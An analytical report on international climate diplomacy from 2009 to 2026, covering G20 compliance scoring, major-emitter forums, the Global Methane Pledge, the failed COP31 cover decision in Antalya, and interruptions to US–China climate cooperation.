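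A respectable compliance score on the G20's subsidy promise can mean little. Happaerts and Bruyninckx cite an early score of 65%, but they also cite Lang, who found errors in the calculation and concluded in 2011 that no member had made a real reform because of the promise. The G20 Research Group's *2020 G20 Riyadh Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2021) gave the same promise 55% in July 2021. The *2020 G20 Riyadh Summit Final Compliance Report* (2021) raised the score to 70% that November, partly because the United States had gone from −1 to +1. The following year, G20 subsidies more than quadrupled. The group scores what governments do in the year between summits, so it can reward them for announcing a policy before the policy affects spending.

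For the coal promise, the scoring probably errs in the other direction. Dawe, Dobson and Ignatov (2022), in *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report*, give it only 33%. Some of the individual scores are hard to reconcile:

| Member | Score | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | +1 | Promised at COP26 to end most public support for fossil fuels abroad by the end of 2022 |
| France | 0 | Made the same promise |
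| Saudi Arabia | +1 | Gets most of its own energy from oil and gas |
| Brazil, Argentina and Mexico | −1 | Announced nothing |
| Japan | 0 | Dropped two foreign projects in June 2022 |
| China | −1 | Repeated its pledge without a deadline |

Germany did not receive full marks because its promise was a year too late. Saudi Arabia received +1, although its own energy supply has no bearing on whether it finances coal plants elsewhere. Brazil, Argentina and Mexico scored −1, even though the analysts identified no coal plants that they were financing abroad. If these three had also received +1, the average would have risen from 33% to about 48%. South Korea scored −1 too, partly because its main announcement came before the scoring period began.

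The G20 Research Group never scored the renewables promise. Raina and Batra assessed only 9 of the 290 commitments from New Delhi, and those nine averaged 85%. The nearest figure is an interim score of 75% for a promise to expand low-emission power, in the group's *2022 G20 Bali Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2023). The highest score among the nine New Delhi commitments was 100%, for a promise to promote cooperation and "further discussions" on governing artificial intelligence. A promise to "undertake work" on access to climate funds scored 98%. Members can keep promises like these by holding meetings, so a high average may reflect what the leaders chose to promise more than what they changed.

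### From G20 declarations to UN decisions

It may be fairer to judge the G20 by whether its texts help the UN talks. Happaerts and Bruyninckx saw little sign of this up to 2011. G20 members were divided over the same issues as countries in the UN talks, and they had no common position to take to a COP. Happaerts and Bruyninckx thought the G20 could be more useful for technical work, such as the climate finance report that leaders at the Pittsburgh summit requested from their finance ministers.

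Later summits had more visible effects. The Rome summit ended on 31 October 2021, as COP26 opened in Glasgow. WRI's *G20 Leaders Call for Greater Climate Ambition Ahead of COP26 Summit* (2021) noted the leaders' support for stronger national action in the 2020s and for net zero emissions by around mid-century. Their declaration was the first by G20 leaders to mention the 1.5°C limit. Two weeks later, the parties in Glasgow resolved to pursue that limit and called on countries to phase out "inefficient" fossil fuel subsidies. It had taken 12 years for the subsidy language from the G20's Pittsburgh summit to reach a COP decision, and "inefficient" was still undefined.

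The renewables goal progressed faster. S&P Global expected the New Delhi declaration to serve as a working document for COP28, which opened in Dubai less than three months later. COP28's parties called for tripling renewable capacity by 2030. IRENA and the COP28 organisers were already promoting this goal before the G20 accepted it. But once China, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia had accepted it in New Delhi, they could hardly object to it in Dubai. This is the best evidence that agreement among a few large countries can make agreement among all countries easier.

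The same conference is also evidence against small groups. In New Delhi, the G20 leaders had failed to agree to reduce the use of fossil fuels in general, which Saudi Arabia opposed. In Dubai, nearly 200 governments, including every G20 government, agreed to call for "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems". The larger meeting got further on the harder question, perhaps because oil producers were more reluctant to be seen blocking a deal that so many vulnerable countries wanted.

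### When a member or host objects

Because the G20 works by consensus, any member can weaken a declaration, and the others have had to decide how much to concede for that member's signature. In March 2017, two months after Trump first took office, the G20's finance ministers left climate finance out of their statement. By the leaders' summit in Hamburg that July, Trump had announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Germany, the host, let the declaration state both positions rather than look for wording that all the members could accept. The declaration took note of the American decision, and the other leaders stated that the agreement was irreversible.

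This let the other members promise more than they could have in a common text. The Global Solutions Initiative counts 22 climate commitments at Hamburg, more than at any earlier summit, compared with 2 the year before. The next summit, in Buenos Aires, produced 3. The United States also did badly on the Hamburg summit's promises overall, scoring 68% against an average of 87%. Only Turkey scored lower.

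Trump's second administration went further and boycotted the November 2025 summit in Johannesburg. South Africa had chosen the slogan "solidarity, equality, sustainability", which Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called a euphemism for "DEI and climate change", according to the Stimson Center's *The U.S. G20 Presidency*. Trump also accused South Africa of persecuting its white Afrikaner minority, a claim the article describes as debunked.

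The other members adopted a declaration without him. IISD reports that 17 countries, the European Union and the African Union supported its climate language despite American opposition and Argentina's attempts to avoid the subject. But the declaration did not repeat the 2009 subsidy promise. It is hard to blame this omission on the United States alone, because members willing to override its objections to climate language could have done the same for subsidies.

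A G20 host has more control than an ordinary member, and the United States took over the presidency in December 2025. Naidoo and Gulati (2025), in *Can G20 South Africa shift the global climate action agenda?*, had called the G20 arguably the most powerful of the existing minilateral groups, but expected the American presidency to dilute the group's climate work. The United States limited the agenda to deregulation, affordable energy, technology and trade. It also refused to invite South Africa, so South Africa could not play the previous host's usual part in the troika. According to Deutsche Afrika Stiftung's *Press Review CW 51/2025* (2025), South Africa asked other members not to boycott the meetings in protest and suspended its own G20 activities until the United Kingdom takes over the presidency.

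In late June 2026 the sherpas met in Washington to work on the leaders' declaration. Two delegates told the South China Morning Post that the United States had pressed to remove language on the energy transition, poverty reduction and gender (Patrick 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*). In September the energy ministers reached a consensus in Houston. The Lowy Institute's *The G20 under Trump* lists their four subjects as household energy access, faster approval of infrastructure, water resilience and supplies of critical minerals. None of these is directly about reducing emissions.

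Removing climate from the agenda did not end disagreement on the G20's other subjects, though supporters of small groups often argue that a short agenda makes agreement easier, and the Lowy Institute accepts that the G20 had taken on too many subjects. China objected to several paragraphs of the finance ministers' statement, including those on imbalances in the world economy. Trade ministers could not agree on forced labour or excess industrial capacity. A meeting that Rubio hosted in Atlanta at the end of October ended without a joint communiqué, according to EconoTimes' *G20 Ministers End Atlanta Talks Without Consensus on Several Security Issues* (2026).

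The leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. On 4 December the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (2026) quoted a Russian ambassador as saying that members still disagreed on parts of the declaration. Bazanov and Kostina (2026) reported in the newspaper Izvestia that the United States wanted the declaration to endorse new rules for world trade, against the wishes of other members. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) lists "affordable energy abundance" as one of the summit's three themes. It also includes an article by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, on artificial intelligence, climate and the agenda for 2027, when the United Kingdom will host.

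## Major-emitter meetings as the United States left, returned and left again, 2017–2026

The Major Economies Forum met only when an American president convened it, and Donald Trump never did so in his first term. In June 2017 he also announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Governments that wanted the major emitters to keep meeting had to organise the meetings without the United States.

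### The exits and the return

Trump's first withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 4 November 2020, the earliest date the agreement allowed. The United States rejoined under Joe Biden on 19 February 2021, less than four months later, according to the news site 21st Century Chronicle.

The second exit was quicker to arrange. Rejoining had restarted the three-year wait before the United States could give notice, but that ended in February 2024, before Trump was elected again. He gave notice on 27 January 2025, a week after returning to office. The exit took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' notice to the agreement's other parties, *United States of America* (2025).

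Trump then announced on 7 January 2026 that the United States would leave the UN climate convention, the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. He had not taken this step in his first term. Lawyers writing for Just Security noted that his memorandum described withdrawal as "ceasing participation in or funding to" UN bodies, which a government can do without leaving a treaty. The formal notice followed on 27 February, and the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) gives 27 February 2027 as the date of exit. In December 2026 the United States is therefore outside the Paris Agreement but still a party to the convention, although it sent no delegation to the last two COPs.

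No country other than the United States has ever announced that it would leave the convention, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*. AsiaOne's *Climate fight will not stall because certain countries drop out, China says* (2026) reports that no other country had followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement by June 2026.

### The Ministerial on Climate Action

The EU, China and Canada started the Ministerial on Climate Action as a substitute for the forum in September 2017, when they invited ministers from more than 30 countries to Montréal. The Government of Canada's *Ministerial meetings on climate action* lists later meetings in Brussels, Stockholm and online. The three conveners share control of the group, so it can continue if one of them loses interest.

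The Ministerial has no fixed membership. It invites major economies and governments with a special role in the UN talks, above all the host of the next COP. About 40 ministers and other climate leaders attended in 2021. The Government of Canada's *9th Ministerial meeting on climate action* (2025) reports that 25 governments attended the 2025 meeting in Toronto. Presidents and prime ministers do not take part. The aim is to discuss the main issues for the coming COP, according to *Outcome of the 10th Ministerial on Climate Action (MOCA)* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of the Environment. This is much closer to what the forum did for ministers before Paris than to what its leaders attempted at L'Aquila.

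The tenth meeting was in Brussels on 22 and 23 June 2026. The three conveners met ministers and chief negotiators from 25 countries, including Turkey and Australia, which were to lead COP31 together that November. Huang Runqiu, China's environment minister, told them that international climate talks would keep their pace even if some governments stayed away, AsiaOne reports. He also argued that the energy crisis caused by the war in Iran had strengthened the case for low-carbon energy. On the sidelines, according to Pacheco (2026), he said that changing political circumstances must not weaken international cooperation, apparently referring to Trump.

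AsiaOne describes mounting tension between two of the conveners, the EU and China, over trade and China's dominance of clean-technology supply chains. In Brussels, the EU's climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, emphasised renewable energy, Canada's minister stressed that climate action is compatible with growth, and Huang emphasised full implementation of the Paris Agreement. Japan's ministry reports no common position on fossil fuels or finance, which would divide COP31 five months later.

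Ministers and officials from nearly 40 countries had met the COP31 hosts in Copenhagen only a month earlier, according to the Copenhagen Climate Ministerial's *Co-Chairs' Summary* (2026), so the problem was not a lack of opportunity to talk.

### The forum under Biden

Biden revived the Major Economies Forum in April 2021, during a larger online summit of world leaders. Some leaders announced stronger national pledges there, and others promised to do so later. He convened the forum again by video in September 2021, June 2022 and April 2023.

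| Meeting | Original 17 members taking part | Other governments | Main announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 September 2021 | 13 (not Brazil, Canada, France or South Africa) | Argentina and Bangladesh | Early support for the Global Methane Pledge |
| 17 June 2022 | 14 (not Brazil, Russia or South Africa) | Nine, including Egypt, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam | Five joint initiatives, on methane, demonstration plants, electric vehicles, shipping and fertiliser |
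| 20 April 2023 | 15 (not Russia or South Africa) | Argentina, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates | Seven joint initiatives, including methane finance, carbon capture, forests and development-bank lending |

China, India and Russia, three of the world's four largest emitting countries, did not send their leaders to the forum's September 2021 meeting. According to the White House, their representatives and Germany's met John Kerry, by then Biden's climate envoy, in a separate session. Biden told the others that he wanted to use the forum to launch joint projects modelled on the methane pledge. Members had previously used it to look for wording that all of them could accept in a UN agreement. Under the new approach, each member could join only the projects it wanted.

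China and India attended in both 2022 and 2023 but joined none of the 12 initiatives that the White House listed for those meetings. Russia, which had invaded Ukraine in February 2022, took part in neither meeting. Brazil returned in 2023, after Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva became president. It joined none of that year's initiatives, but Lula repeated his promise to end deforestation by 2030.

The forum still brought together most of the world's emissions, but each initiative covered only the countries that signed up to it. The United States, the European Commission, Germany and Norway supported a project to make fertiliser use more efficient. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates joined a challenge on carbon capture. Oil producers tend to like carbon capture because it does not require them to produce less oil. These initiatives were coalitions of countries that already wanted to act, and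 they happened to form at a meeting of major emitters.

Some of the promises came with money. The United States and the European Commission listed more than $50 billion of planned investment in demonstration plants, towards the $90 billion target that members of Mission Innovation had declined to divide among themselves. Other announcements probably owed little to the forum. Australia told the June 2022 meeting that it would cut emissions to 43% below their 2005 level by 2030, but Australians had elected a new government with that policy the month before.

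A country's signature was also a poor guide to its performance. According to the White House, seven members and Norway adopted a goal in 2023 for zero-emission models to make up over half of the cars and other light vehicles sold worldwide in 2030. China, which leads the world in electric car sales, did not join them.

At the 2023 meeting, the European Commission proposed global targets for renewable energy and energy efficiency, to be ready by COP28. The proposal was not on the list of initiatives, but it got further than they did. By the end of that year, the G20 and then the COP had accepted the goal of tripling renewable capacity.

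### The Global Methane Pledge

The forum's best-known product under Biden was the Global Methane Pledge, which the United States and the EU launched at COP26 in November 2021. Cutting methane emissions slows warming quickly because the gas traps far more heat than carbon dioxide but breaks down within about a decade. Members promise to help reduce the world's human-caused methane emissions by at least 30% between 2020 and 2030, but the target isn't divided among them, so no member can individually miss it.

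The pledge grew as Naím had hoped small agreements would. Its first supporters, in September 2021, accounted for just over a fifth of the world's methane emissions. More than 100 countries joined at the launch, and membership has since reached 159 countries plus the EU, according to the IEA's *No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025*. Members produce nearly three quarters of the world's oil and gas and about 65% of that sector's methane emissions.

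China, India and Russia, three of the largest methane emitters, have not signed the Global Methane Pledge, although China adopted a national methane plan in 2023 that covers energy, agriculture and waste. NewClimate's *Global Methane Pledge* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate by Climate Action Tracker that the signatories would probably cut an extra 0.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year by 2030. If every country took part, the cut could be 1.4 to 2.4 billion tonnes.

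NewClimate found in July 2026 that methane emissions were higher than in 2020 and that the world was not on track for the target. The IEA sees no sign that methane emissions from energy fell in 2025. The UN's projections for 2030 are in the Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Global Methane Status Report 2025* (2025). The figures below come from accounts of that report in Inside Climate News' *International Effort to Curb Emissions of a Climate Super Pollutant Falls Short* and Down To Earth's *Global Methane Status Report warns of rising emissions*.

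| Scenario | World methane emissions in 2030, compared with 2020 |
|---|---|
| Present course | 5% higher |
| Governments carry out all their national pledges and methane plans | 8% lower |
| All technically feasible measures | 32% lower |
| Target of the pledge | At least 30% lower |

The last two rows show that the 159 signatories cannot reach the pledge's target by themselves. Even if every country, including China, India and Russia, took every feasible measure, the world would beat the target by only two percentage points. But the absent countries are not responsible for the whole shortfall, since many signatories have not done what they promised.

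The pledge may still have done some good. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition finds that emissions in 2030 are now likely to be lower than earlier forecast, because of national policies, regulation of particular industries and changes in markets. Colombia, Nigeria and the EU have introduced broad methane regulations, which the IEA describes as a way of carrying out their pledges. It is hard to say how many of these rules they would have adopted without the pledge.

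### China declines to lead

When Trump returned to office in 2025, many governments hoped that China would take over the American role in the UN talks. China sent $132 billion of clean technology and investment to developing countries that year, almost as much as all the climate finance from rich countries, according to a Reuters analysis cited in AsiaOne's *Why China is unwilling to be the world's next climate leader* (2026). Reports had also suggested that China might host COP33 in 2028.

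China decided against hosting a COP, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters during COP31. Hosts come under pressure to set more ambitious climate targets, and groups tied to China's coal industry oppose such a target. A larger diplomatic role might also bring demands for China to give more climate aid, and reopen the argument over whether the world's second-largest economy should still count as a developing country. One person who knew the government's thinking said it already considered itself the leader in renewable technology and saw no reason to host one.

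These reasons are about burdens that China can avoid by staying in the background. It already sells solar panels and electric cars around the world without having to broker an agreement between Saudi Arabia and the EU.

China stayed in the talks. Its delegation negotiated on all 165 agenda items in Antalya and held more than 50 bilateral ministerial meetings, according to *Chinese environmental official expresses 'deep disappointment' as COP31 ends without major deal* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-owned newspaper. But diplomats told Reuters that it kept to its usual positions: more money and faster cuts from rich countries, and no specific targets for phasing out fossil fuels. It pushed hardest on trade, where it wanted language against barriers to green goods. China would have gained directly from that, because the United States and the EU had both put tariffs on its electric cars.

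### COP31 in Antalya

COP31 opened in Antalya, Turkey, on 9 November 2026 and ended on 22 November, two days late. Murat Kurum, Turkey's environment minister, presided, and the Australian minister Chris Bowen ran the negotiations. They wanted the conference to adopt an "Antalya Pact", an overall political statement (known as a cover decision) to accompany the COP's more technical decisions.

Saudi Arabia and Russia blocked any mention of fossil fuels in the pact, according to allAfrica's *How Did the COP31 Climate Agreement Fall Apart* (2026). The Turkish and Australian organisers offered language on electrification instead. Saudi Arabia appeared ready to accept that wording, but the EU, Panama, Belize, the Marshall Islands and Vanuatu were not. Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026) counts at least 32 countries that rejected the final text, most of them presumably the EU's 27 members.

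About 130 countries backed a letter asking the conference to reflect the 2023 Dubai promise to move away from fossil fuels, but The COP Observatory's *Who gets to explain a failure?* (2026) points out that far fewer objected when the pact came up for adoption. Some news reports nevertheless said that 130 countries had walked out.

African governments objected instead to the draft's terms on money for adapting to climate change. It promised to triple this money by 2035 but gave no starting figure, and it no longer included a proposal for at least $120 billion a year. Ghana's environment minister was about a minute into a statement for the African Group when Kurum cut her off, although he had just let the EU speak. Even so, the African Group was willing to accept the pact.

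Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, hold the EU mainly responsible for the pact's collapse. They write for the Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries. Their anonymous sources say that the EU threatened to reject any pact without a reference to moving away from fossil fuels, while groups representing more than 100 developing countries did not support the demand. They also report that the presidency did not consult several developing-country groups in the last three days of negotiations, much as Denmark had kept most delegations uninformed at Copenhagen.

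The conference failed only in part. Cover decisions are optional, and the parties adopted many of the separate items on their agenda, including one on help for workers and communities affected by the energy transition. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) describes several of these outcomes as limited or procedural. The parties could not agree to continue their programme on cutting emissions because Russia and the Arab Group rejected the text (Chatterjee, *Failure to agree on continuation of Mitigation Work Programme*, 2026).

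Smaller coalitions did better outside the formal talks. Around 80 countries, including China and the EU's members, signed a pledge to raise electricity's share of the world's final energy use from about 23% to 35% by 2035. Another group, which wants to move away from fossil fuels, drew 57 countries to its first conference in Colombia earlier in 2026. Tuvalu's climate minister expects about 90 at the next one, according to The Straits Times' *Can climate diplomacy build on the collapse of COP31?* (2026). In the same article, Fiji's chief negotiator warned that he knew of no way other than the COP to hold governments to their legal commitments.

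### How much American absence explains

Many people in Antalya thought the conference had suffered from the absence of the United States. James Fletcher, who led the Caribbean countries' delegation, told Reuters that no party had enough weight to bring the two sides together. Several participants told Nuttall, in *War and US absence weigh on failed COP31 climate talks*, that Washington, under a cooperative president, could rally China and Saudi Arabia in a way that Europe could not. She cites a surprise US–China agreement that helped rescue COP26. The Norwegian commentary *COP31-sammenbruddet*, published by Energi og Klima, argues that a Democratic administration could have used pressure and incentives to bring Saudi Arabia into a deal.

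Earlier conferences give this argument some support, but not much.

| Conference | United States | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen, 2009 | The president negotiated in person | Parties only took note of the main text |
| Paris, 2015 | Active | Paris Agreement |
| Glasgow, 2021 | Active | Cover decision |
| Dubai, 2023 | Active | Agreement to move away from fossil fuels |
| Belém, 2025 | Absent | Cover decision without a plan on fossil fuels |
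| Antalya, 2026 | Absent | No cover decision |

Copenhagen failed to adopt its main text even though the American president had helped to negotiate it in person. Zhang (2026) also recalls this precedent in *COP31落下帷幕 气候多边主义承压前行*, written for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Belém produced a cover decision without an American delegation. Saudi Arabia and Russia resisted language on fossil fuels in both Belém and Antalya. The EU and its allies eventually accepted a text without a plan to phase out fossil fuels in Belém, but refused to do so in Antalya. Their change of position explains the different results better than American absence, which was the same in both years.

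The absence of the United States may do more to explain why the text was so weak in the first place. In Dubai, with the United States taking part, Saudi Arabia and Russia accepted a sentence on fossil fuels that they would not let the parties repeat in 2025 and 2026. But the reaction to Dubai may also have made those two governments more determined. Sweden's chief negotiator thought they were blocking more because the move to clean energy was speeding up.

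The loss of American money made bargaining over adaptation harder, since the United States had been one of the largest donors. Other donors were also reluctant. Hoekstra had described the prospects for finance as "dead in the water" before the conference began, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, told Nuttall that the EU was now more concerned with defence spending. The African Group, which complained most about finance, would still have let the text through, so finance did not directly block the pact.

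The people who regretted the United States' absence from Antalya were mostly thinking of a different American government. *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (Volcovici, 2026) reports that Democratic lawmakers and governors attended in large numbers and promised that their country would return to the Paris Agreement "with humility". They could not negotiate, but officials sent by Trump could have, because the United States was still a party to the convention. Those officials would probably have sided with Saudi Arabia on fossil fuels, since the Trump administration had spent the summer trying to remove the energy transition from the G20's declaration.

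## How political shocks interrupted United States–China climate cooperation, 2017–2026

Diplomats in Antalya felt the absence of the United States partly because earlier American governments had often settled disputes with China in bilateral talks before or during a COP. Those talks broke down four times between 2017 and 2026, twice when Donald Trump took office, once over Taiwan, and once over a Chinese balloon.

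### The lapse after 2017

The joint announcements of the Obama years stopped under Trump, and the two governments reached no new climate agreements, although the joint research center kept some scientists in contact. *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out* (Stanway, 2021) describes a four-year American hiatus in climate diplomacy.

The change of government is enough to explain this break. Trump rejected the Paris Agreement and began undoing Obama's climate rules, so his officials had no targets to coordinate with China's. The wider relationship was also worsening. The United States officially labelled China a strategic competitor and, from 2018, raised tariffs on many Chinese goods. Climate talks had already lapsed by then, but the hostility outlasted Trump's first term. According to the podcast *Positive Breakthroughs*, cooperation had much weaker political foundations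 under Biden than under Obama.

China meanwhile found other partners, including the EU and Canada in the Ministerial on Climate Action. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wrote in a letter that China began seeking a leading role in climate diplomacy when Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement.

### The two statements of 2021

Biden made John Kerry his climate envoy, and China brought back Xie Zhenhua, who had negotiated with the Obama administration. They met in Shanghai on 15 and 16 April 2021. Their *China-U.S. Joint Statement Addressing the Climate Crisis* (2021) made two fairly definite promises. Each country would prepare, by COP26 that November, a long-term strategy for net zero emissions or carbon neutrality, and would phase down HFCs as the Kigali Amendment required. Both published their strategies in time and later ratified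 the amendment. Most of the rest of the statement listed subjects for further discussion, including efficient buildings and shipping.

The second statement, the *U.S.-China Joint Glasgow Declaration on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s* (2021), came on 10 November, near the end of COP26. China said it would develop a national plan to cut methane before the next COP. Dialogue Earth points out that China had stayed out of the Global Methane Pledge a week earlier. A national plan let it act on methane without accepting other countries' target. Both governments also intended to submit their 2035 climate targets in 2025 and to set up a working group that would meet regularly.

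Joanna Lewis called the declaration an "agreement to hold more meetings", according to Legal Planet's *Making Sense of the US-China Joint Glasgow Declaration* (2021). This is fair to most of the text, since the American goal of carbon-free electricity by 2035 and the Chinese promise to reduce coal use from 2026 were already existing policy. The article was a little more hopeful, because the declaration interrupted a period of rising tension and the working group would let each side learn about the other's policies.

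### The "oasis" dispute

Kerry wanted to keep climate separate from the two countries' disputes over trade, human rights and the origins of COVID-19. He reasoned that warming would harm both countries however those disputes turned out, so neither would be doing the other a favour by cutting emissions. According to Stanway, Kerry told Chinese leaders that climate was "not ideological, not partisan, and not a geostrategic weapon".

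Asia Society reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Zhao Lijian, had rejected this separation early in 2021. After the Shanghai meeting, China appeared to have accepted it, according to The China Project's *U.S. and China commit to ‘taking enhanced climate actions’*. But on 1 September the foreign minister, Wang Yi, told Kerry by video link that China had not. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's official account, *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021), he argued that the Americans wanted climate to be an "oasis" in the relationship, but that an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later become desert too. Wang asked the United States to stop treating China as a threat and to act on the lists of complaints that China had given American diplomats that July.

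China's stated reason for linking climate to other subjects was trust. After the 2022 suspension, *China suspends climate talks with US* (Hou, 2022) cited a senior climate expert who considered political trust a precondition for any cooperation between the two countries. In *Climate crisis*, the South China Morning Post columnist Shi gives a more pragmatic reason, that China saw climate as one part of a grand bargain. Biden had called climate a core national security priority, so China could hope for something in return for cooperating. But Kerry's job covered only climate, and Biden would not trade concessions on other subjects for it, so Kerry had very little to offer.

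The dispute between Kerry and Wang showed that once governments link two subjects, a quarrel over one can stop progress on the other. This is a disadvantage of the trades across subjects that supporters of small groups recommend.

Alex Wang, a climate law professor at UCLA, told Stanway that China's leaders had long said they acted on climate because it benefited China, and that if that was true, tension with the United States should not slow them down. His argument also makes Kerry's talks look less important, since a country acting in its own interest does not need another country to persuade it.

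Events in the following year gave each side some support. The two governments issued the Glasgow declaration ten weeks after Wang Yi's warning. In between, the United States had resolved one of China's complaints by dropping its attempt to extradite Meng Wanzhou, a Huawei executive, but most of the others remained. This showed that cooperation could continue despite a poor relationship. The following August, however, China suspended climate talks with the United States because of a dispute outside climate policy, as Wang Yi's warning had implied it might.

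### Taiwan, the balloon and Sunnylands

Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in early August 2022. According to PBS, she was the highest-ranking American official to go there in 25 years. China, which considers Taiwan part of its territory, fired missiles around and over the island. On 5 August, China's foreign ministry listed eight further responses in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). It cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended five kinds of civilian cooperation, including talks on climate change.

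Pelosi's visit had no connection with climate policy, and neither country had broken a climate promise. The suspension of climate talks lasted just over three months, until Biden and Xi agreed in Bali on 14 November 2022, during COP27, to resume them. The two countries did not agree to restore their military talks until a year later, so climate cooperation recovered sooner than some other subjects, though it was never insulated from political disputes.

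Cooperation recovered slowly. In February 2023 the US military shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and senior officials again stopped meeting for several months. Kerry did not travel to Beijing until July. He and Xie met again in November at Sunnylands, where Obama and Xi had made their HFC deal. The World Resources Institute's *US and China Resume Climate Cooperation Ahead of Biden-Xi Meeting* (2023) treated the statement that followed as confirmation that joint efforts had restarted.

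The *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* (Kerry and Xie, 2023) started the working group that the United States and China had promised two years earlier. Each country aimed to advance at least five large carbon-capture projects by 2030. Both also supported the G20's new goal of tripling the world's renewable capacity, but did not promise to triple their own.

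In *Analysis on U.S.-China Sunnylands Statement*, Li Shuo (2023), a Chinese climate policy analyst, noted that neither side made a groundbreaking domestic commitment of the kind Obama and Xi had made. He attributed this to domestic politics in both countries and to their bad relations, but he found progress on two points. China confirmed that its 2035 target would cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases, which its earlier targets had left ambiguous. It was also willing for the first time to discuss an absolute fall in power station emissions during the 2020s. Li thought the agreement gave COP28, which opened two weeks later, a kind of insurance, because the two largest emitters had already settled the outlines of several disputes.

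China published its methane plan a week before the Sunnylands statement, a year after the Glasgow deadline. The Taiwan quarrel may have contributed to the delay, but three months without talks seems unlikely to have caused all of it.

Kerry and Xie both left their posts in early 2024, and the working group continued under new envoys, John Podesta and Liu Zhenmin. They led its meeting in Washington on 8 and 9 May, according to the *Readout on Meeting of the U.S.-China Working Group on Enhancing Climate Action*. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold meeting on enhancing climate action* (2024) reports that they met again in Beijing from 4 to 6 September and discussed their preparations for the 2035 targets. Local governments held a roundtable alongside the Beijing meeting. China Policy's *PRC holds climate meeting with US at both national and sub-national level* interprets this as a possible safeguard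 against a second Trump presidency.

### The halt from 2025

The safeguard was soon needed. In April 2025 Marco Rubio, Trump's secretary of state, announced the end of the climate envoy's office (Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, *State Department Eliminates Office of the Special Presidential Envoy for Climate*, 2025). Two days later the State Department told staff of its Office of Global Change, which ran the country's climate negotiations, that the office would also close, according to three people who knew of the decision (Schonhardt, *Rubio eliminates office that oversees climate talks*, 2025). The administration dismissed the last American climate negotiators in July, CNN reported (Nilsen and Paddison, *The US is sitting out the most consequential climate summit*).

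This break will be harder to repair than the one in 2022, because a future American president will first have to rebuild the negotiating staff. In 2022 China suspended the talks, but both countries kept their negotiators, so the two presidents could restart the work with one conversation.

Other governments tried to take over parts of the American role. The United Kingdom signed a climate agreement with China that covered methane. A participant quoted in Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 26 June 2025* (2025) thought the British wanted to work on subjects the United States had left. The EU sought its own deal with China in July. For decades, only the United States had struck meaningful deals with China on emissions, according to *With US out of picture, EU tries to fill the climate void* (Mathiesen and Weise, 2025).

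American states also stayed in contact with China. A speaker on the podcast *Partners in Action (II)* says cooperation with California has gone well. However, a state cannot set a national target or lift a tariff. Li Gao, who led China's delegation at COP30, told AFP he believed the United States would come back "some day" (AFP's *China hopes US will some day return to climate fold*).

### Rivalry over clean technology

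While the talks stopped and started, the two countries competed more and more openly over solar panels, batteries and electric cars. The United States put a 30% tariff on imported solar panels in January 2018. On 14 May 2024, five days after the working group met in Washington, Biden raised the tariff on Chinese electric cars from 25% to 100% and on Chinese solar cells from 25% to 50%. China has restricted exports of several minerals that battery and magnet makers need. The Diplomat (2025) argues that climate has changed from a shared challenge into a zero-sum industrial contest, and that tariffs and export restrictions are disrupting cooperation around the world.

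But the tariffs did not stop the climate talks, and the four breaks that did occur had other causes. China objected to the May 2024 tariff increases but still hosted the working group that September.

| Break | Main cause | Effect on meetings | Policy during the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2020 | Change of US government | Regular climate talks lapsed | United States reversed federal climate rules; China set a 2060 carbon-neutrality goal |
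| August–November 2022 | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | China suspended talks | United States passed its largest climate law |
| February–July 2023 | Chinese balloon | Senior officials postponed meetings | No clear change in either country |
| From 2025 | Change of US government | Talks ended; United States dismissed its negotiators | United States cut clean-energy tax credits; China set a 2035 target |

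The 2022 break is the clearest case of a dispute that stopped meetings but did not affect climate policy. On 16 August, 11 days after China suspended the talks, Biden signed the Inflation Reduction Act, which gave hundreds of billions of dollars in tax credits to clean energy. Only the two changes of government stopped climate policy, and only in the United States.

Clean-technology rivalry gave American politicians a reason to subsidise factories at home, and some voted for the 2022 law partly to compete with China. But the tariffs that came with the rivalry made solar panels more expensive for American buyers and kept cheap Chinese electric cars almost entirely out of the country.

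China's trade dispute extends beyond the United States. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 12 November 2026* (2026) reports that, at the opening of COP31, China, Brazil, South Africa and India jointly criticised protectionist measures such as carbon border charges, which tax imports according to the emissions from making them. The EU has such a charge, so this dispute would continue even if the United States rejoined the talks.

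### What the leaders discussed in 2026

Trump and Xi met often in 2026, so the lack of climate talks did not reflect a general break in relations. Trump went to Beijing in May, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. Fortune (2026) reports that China agreed to buy at least $17 billion of American farm products a year through 2028, and China's commerce ministry said that both sides would lower some tariffs. According to Asia Times, Trump said Xi had also agreed to buy American oil, liquefied natural gas and 200 Boeing aircraft.

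The governments' main concerns were economic. The Lowy Institute lists China's controls on rare earth exports and its $1.2 trillion goods trade surplus among the American complaints, and American controls on semiconductor exports among the Chinese ones.

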